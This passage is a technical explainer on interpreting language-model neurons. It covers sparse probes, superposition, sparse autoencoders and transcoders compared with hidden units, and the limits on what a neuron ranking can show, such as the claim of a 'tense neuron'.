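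A probe is less prone to this illusion than a list of top sentences, because it learns from all the labelled words and not just those that activate a neuron most strongly. But the labelled text often comes from newspapers. If present-tense verbs in a newspaper occur mostly in quotations, a neuron that responds to quoted speech will rank high for tense. Ranking the neurons again on fiction or conversation would reveal the mistake.

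More text from the same corpus can mislead too. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would think the neuron detects a few German words.

### Probes limited to k neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, lowering k from 256 to 1. They scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged words that have the feature) and recall R (the share of words with the feature that the probe flags):

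F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A high score at k = 1 means that one neuron is enough to detect the feature in that dataset. If the score is low at k = 1 and much higher at k = 3, there are several possible reasons:

- **Superposition.** All three neurons respond to the feature, and each also responds to many other things. Only their sum is reliable.
- **A union.** Each neuron covers part of the feature. For "athlete", there might be separate neurons for different sports, and only one is active for any given athlete.
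- **An intersection.** The feature is a combination of simpler ones. "Living female football player" could depend on one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football.
- **Noise removal.** One neuron carries the signal, and the others only cancel its noise.

Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish a union from superposition, but not an intersection from superposition. A jump in the score therefore shows that the probe needs more than one neuron, but not why.

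"Social security" is the best example of superposition in the study. In Pythia-1B, three hidden units in the same layer respond to the phrase, but other inputs can activate them even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the test. Phrases suit superposition because a word can't complete two of them at once, such as "social security" and "prime factors", so their features are never active at the same position.

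The best candidates for dedicated neurons were in the middle layers and responded to particular kinds of text, such as French, Go code or US patents. Zeroing the French neuron in Pythia-70M raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Even the French neuron responded to French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues consider these neurons monosemantic but add that this is extremely hard to prove, since a neuron may have a second function so rare that no ordinary sample of text contains it.

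Neurons for grammar fitted their labels less well. A probe for passive verbs in Pythia-6.9B led to a unit with high recall but low precision: it responded to all passive verbs, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns. A probe for verbs led to a unit with the opposite profile, which responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passives or certain past participles. Both units would rank high for their labels, but "passive neuron" and "verb neuron" would be wrong names. Annotators define a treebank's categories, and a network need not divide words in the same way.

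A neuron can have a high F1 score for a label and still often be active on words without that label, if the test data contain too few negative examples. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of the words with some label and on 1% of all other words. In a balanced test set, its precision is 99%. In ordinary text with 100 labelled words among 100,000 others, it is active on 95 labelled words and 1,000 others, so its precision is 9%. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

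In larger models, probes needed fewer neurons to detect programming languages and facts about people, but about as many to detect parts of speech and compound words. Detecting prefixes and suffixes did not depend on a few neurons, although probes that used every neuron could do it fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the word-piece embeddings already contain this information, so hidden units don't have to compute it.

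### Learned features as an alternative

If neurons mix features, researchers can try to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, often at least eight times as many as the activation vector has dimensions. An encoder converts the vector x into feature activations, f = ReLU(W·x + b), nearly all of which are zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, scaled by their activations, to rebuild x. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active features. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so its features describe what the block computes. *DifFRACT* (2026) finds that, on an image generator, transcoders match or slightly beat autoencoders in accuracy when both use the same number of active features.

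*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many learned features are substantially more monosemantic than neurons and that some causally influence the output. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues used shared grammatical features to change tense and number in translations.

Sparse autoencoder features have worked less well as inputs for probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ranked the features by mean difference on 113 classification tasks, trained probes on the top 16 or 128, and compared these with ordinary probes trained on the whole layer output. The feature probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also had no overall advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

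Learned features can also depend on the corpus. One feature in Gemma-2-9B detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

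One more favourable result concerned a single feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, but many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels, and on those sentences the feature matched the vote much better than an ordinary probe did. However, ordinary probes could also find the sentences with suspicious labels.

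These experiments compare learned features with probes on a whole layer, not with single neurons. Arora and colleagues compared features with neurons in their study of subject–verb agreement. With an older scoring method, they needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features to account for the choice of verb, but with a newer method the difference disappeared. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder leaves some of the activation unexplained. But even a small circuit may not be readable. A short question about the capital of the state containing Dallas involved 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions.

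Shabalin and Piotrowski found a reason why neurons might perform as well as transcoder features. In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, these copies made up 37% of the transcoder's features and 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 6% and 58%. The copies were much rarer in early layers.

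They also ran the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues on nine pairs of a model and a transcoder. The hidden units had the higher average AUC in all nine, whether the probe used one unit or sixteen. Word pairs such as "public health" gave the opposite result. On 1,500 of them, transcoder features beat hidden units at every layer and number of units tested, though the tests covered only the first six layers of each model:

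| Test | Units in the probe | Hidden units | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.883 | 0.843 |
| 113 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Word pairs, first layer of Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.891 | 0.988 |
| Word pairs, first layer of Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

With eight units, transcoder features and hidden units have nearly the same AUC for word pairs, but they differ in what activates them most strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the best single unit for each pair and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the hidden units. A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector in a probing dataset but activate most strongly on something else, and this applies equally to a neuron that ranks first for tense. The transcoder's advantage also depended on how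 it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the top-activating text contained the word pair for 21.7% of pairs with one training method and 2.6% with another, although the AUCs were similar.

Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that the remaining features all correspond to something in the model. When they trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice from different seeds, about 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. But a transcoder of another type had 67,000 recurring features and only 13,000 copies of neurons, so many features that don't copy neurons can be stable too. Some combinations of neurons also seem useful. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and the transcoder combined a few neurons into a cleaner "red" feature.

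Hidden units are a reasonable place to start linguistic work in the middle and later layers, where they did well on broad tasks. Learned features are more promising for specific words and phrases in early layers. The neurons in these comparisons were all hidden units, so neither result supports treating the dimensions of a layer's output as units of analysis.

### Claims that a ranking supports

A ranking depends on a set of neurons, a dataset, a probe and a layer, and an accurate claim names all four. For example: "A linear probe on these ten neurons in layer 7 predicts the tense of English verbs in newspaper text with 95% accuracy." A claim about the set is safer than one about any single member, because duplicates and noise-removing neurons can change individual ranks without changing what the set predicts. Stronger claims need further evidence:

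| Claim | Further evidence |
|---|---|
| This neuron is a better unit than other directions. | It predicts tense better than the best of many random directions in the same layer. |
| It tracks tense in English generally. | It ranks high in several kinds of text, with verbs that were not in the training data. |
| It detects tense by itself. | A probe on this neuron alone has high precision and recall at the natural frequency of the label. |
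| It tracks only tense. | It ranks low for other properties, and text from its whole range of activations shows no other pattern. |
| The model uses it for tense. | Changing it changes the tense of the output and little else. |

Researchers cannot fully establish that a neuron tracks only tense, because it may have another function that the text and labels they examined don't cover. A ranking can support the claim that a neuron is among the ten most informative about tense in a particular corpus, but it can't support the label "tense neuron".
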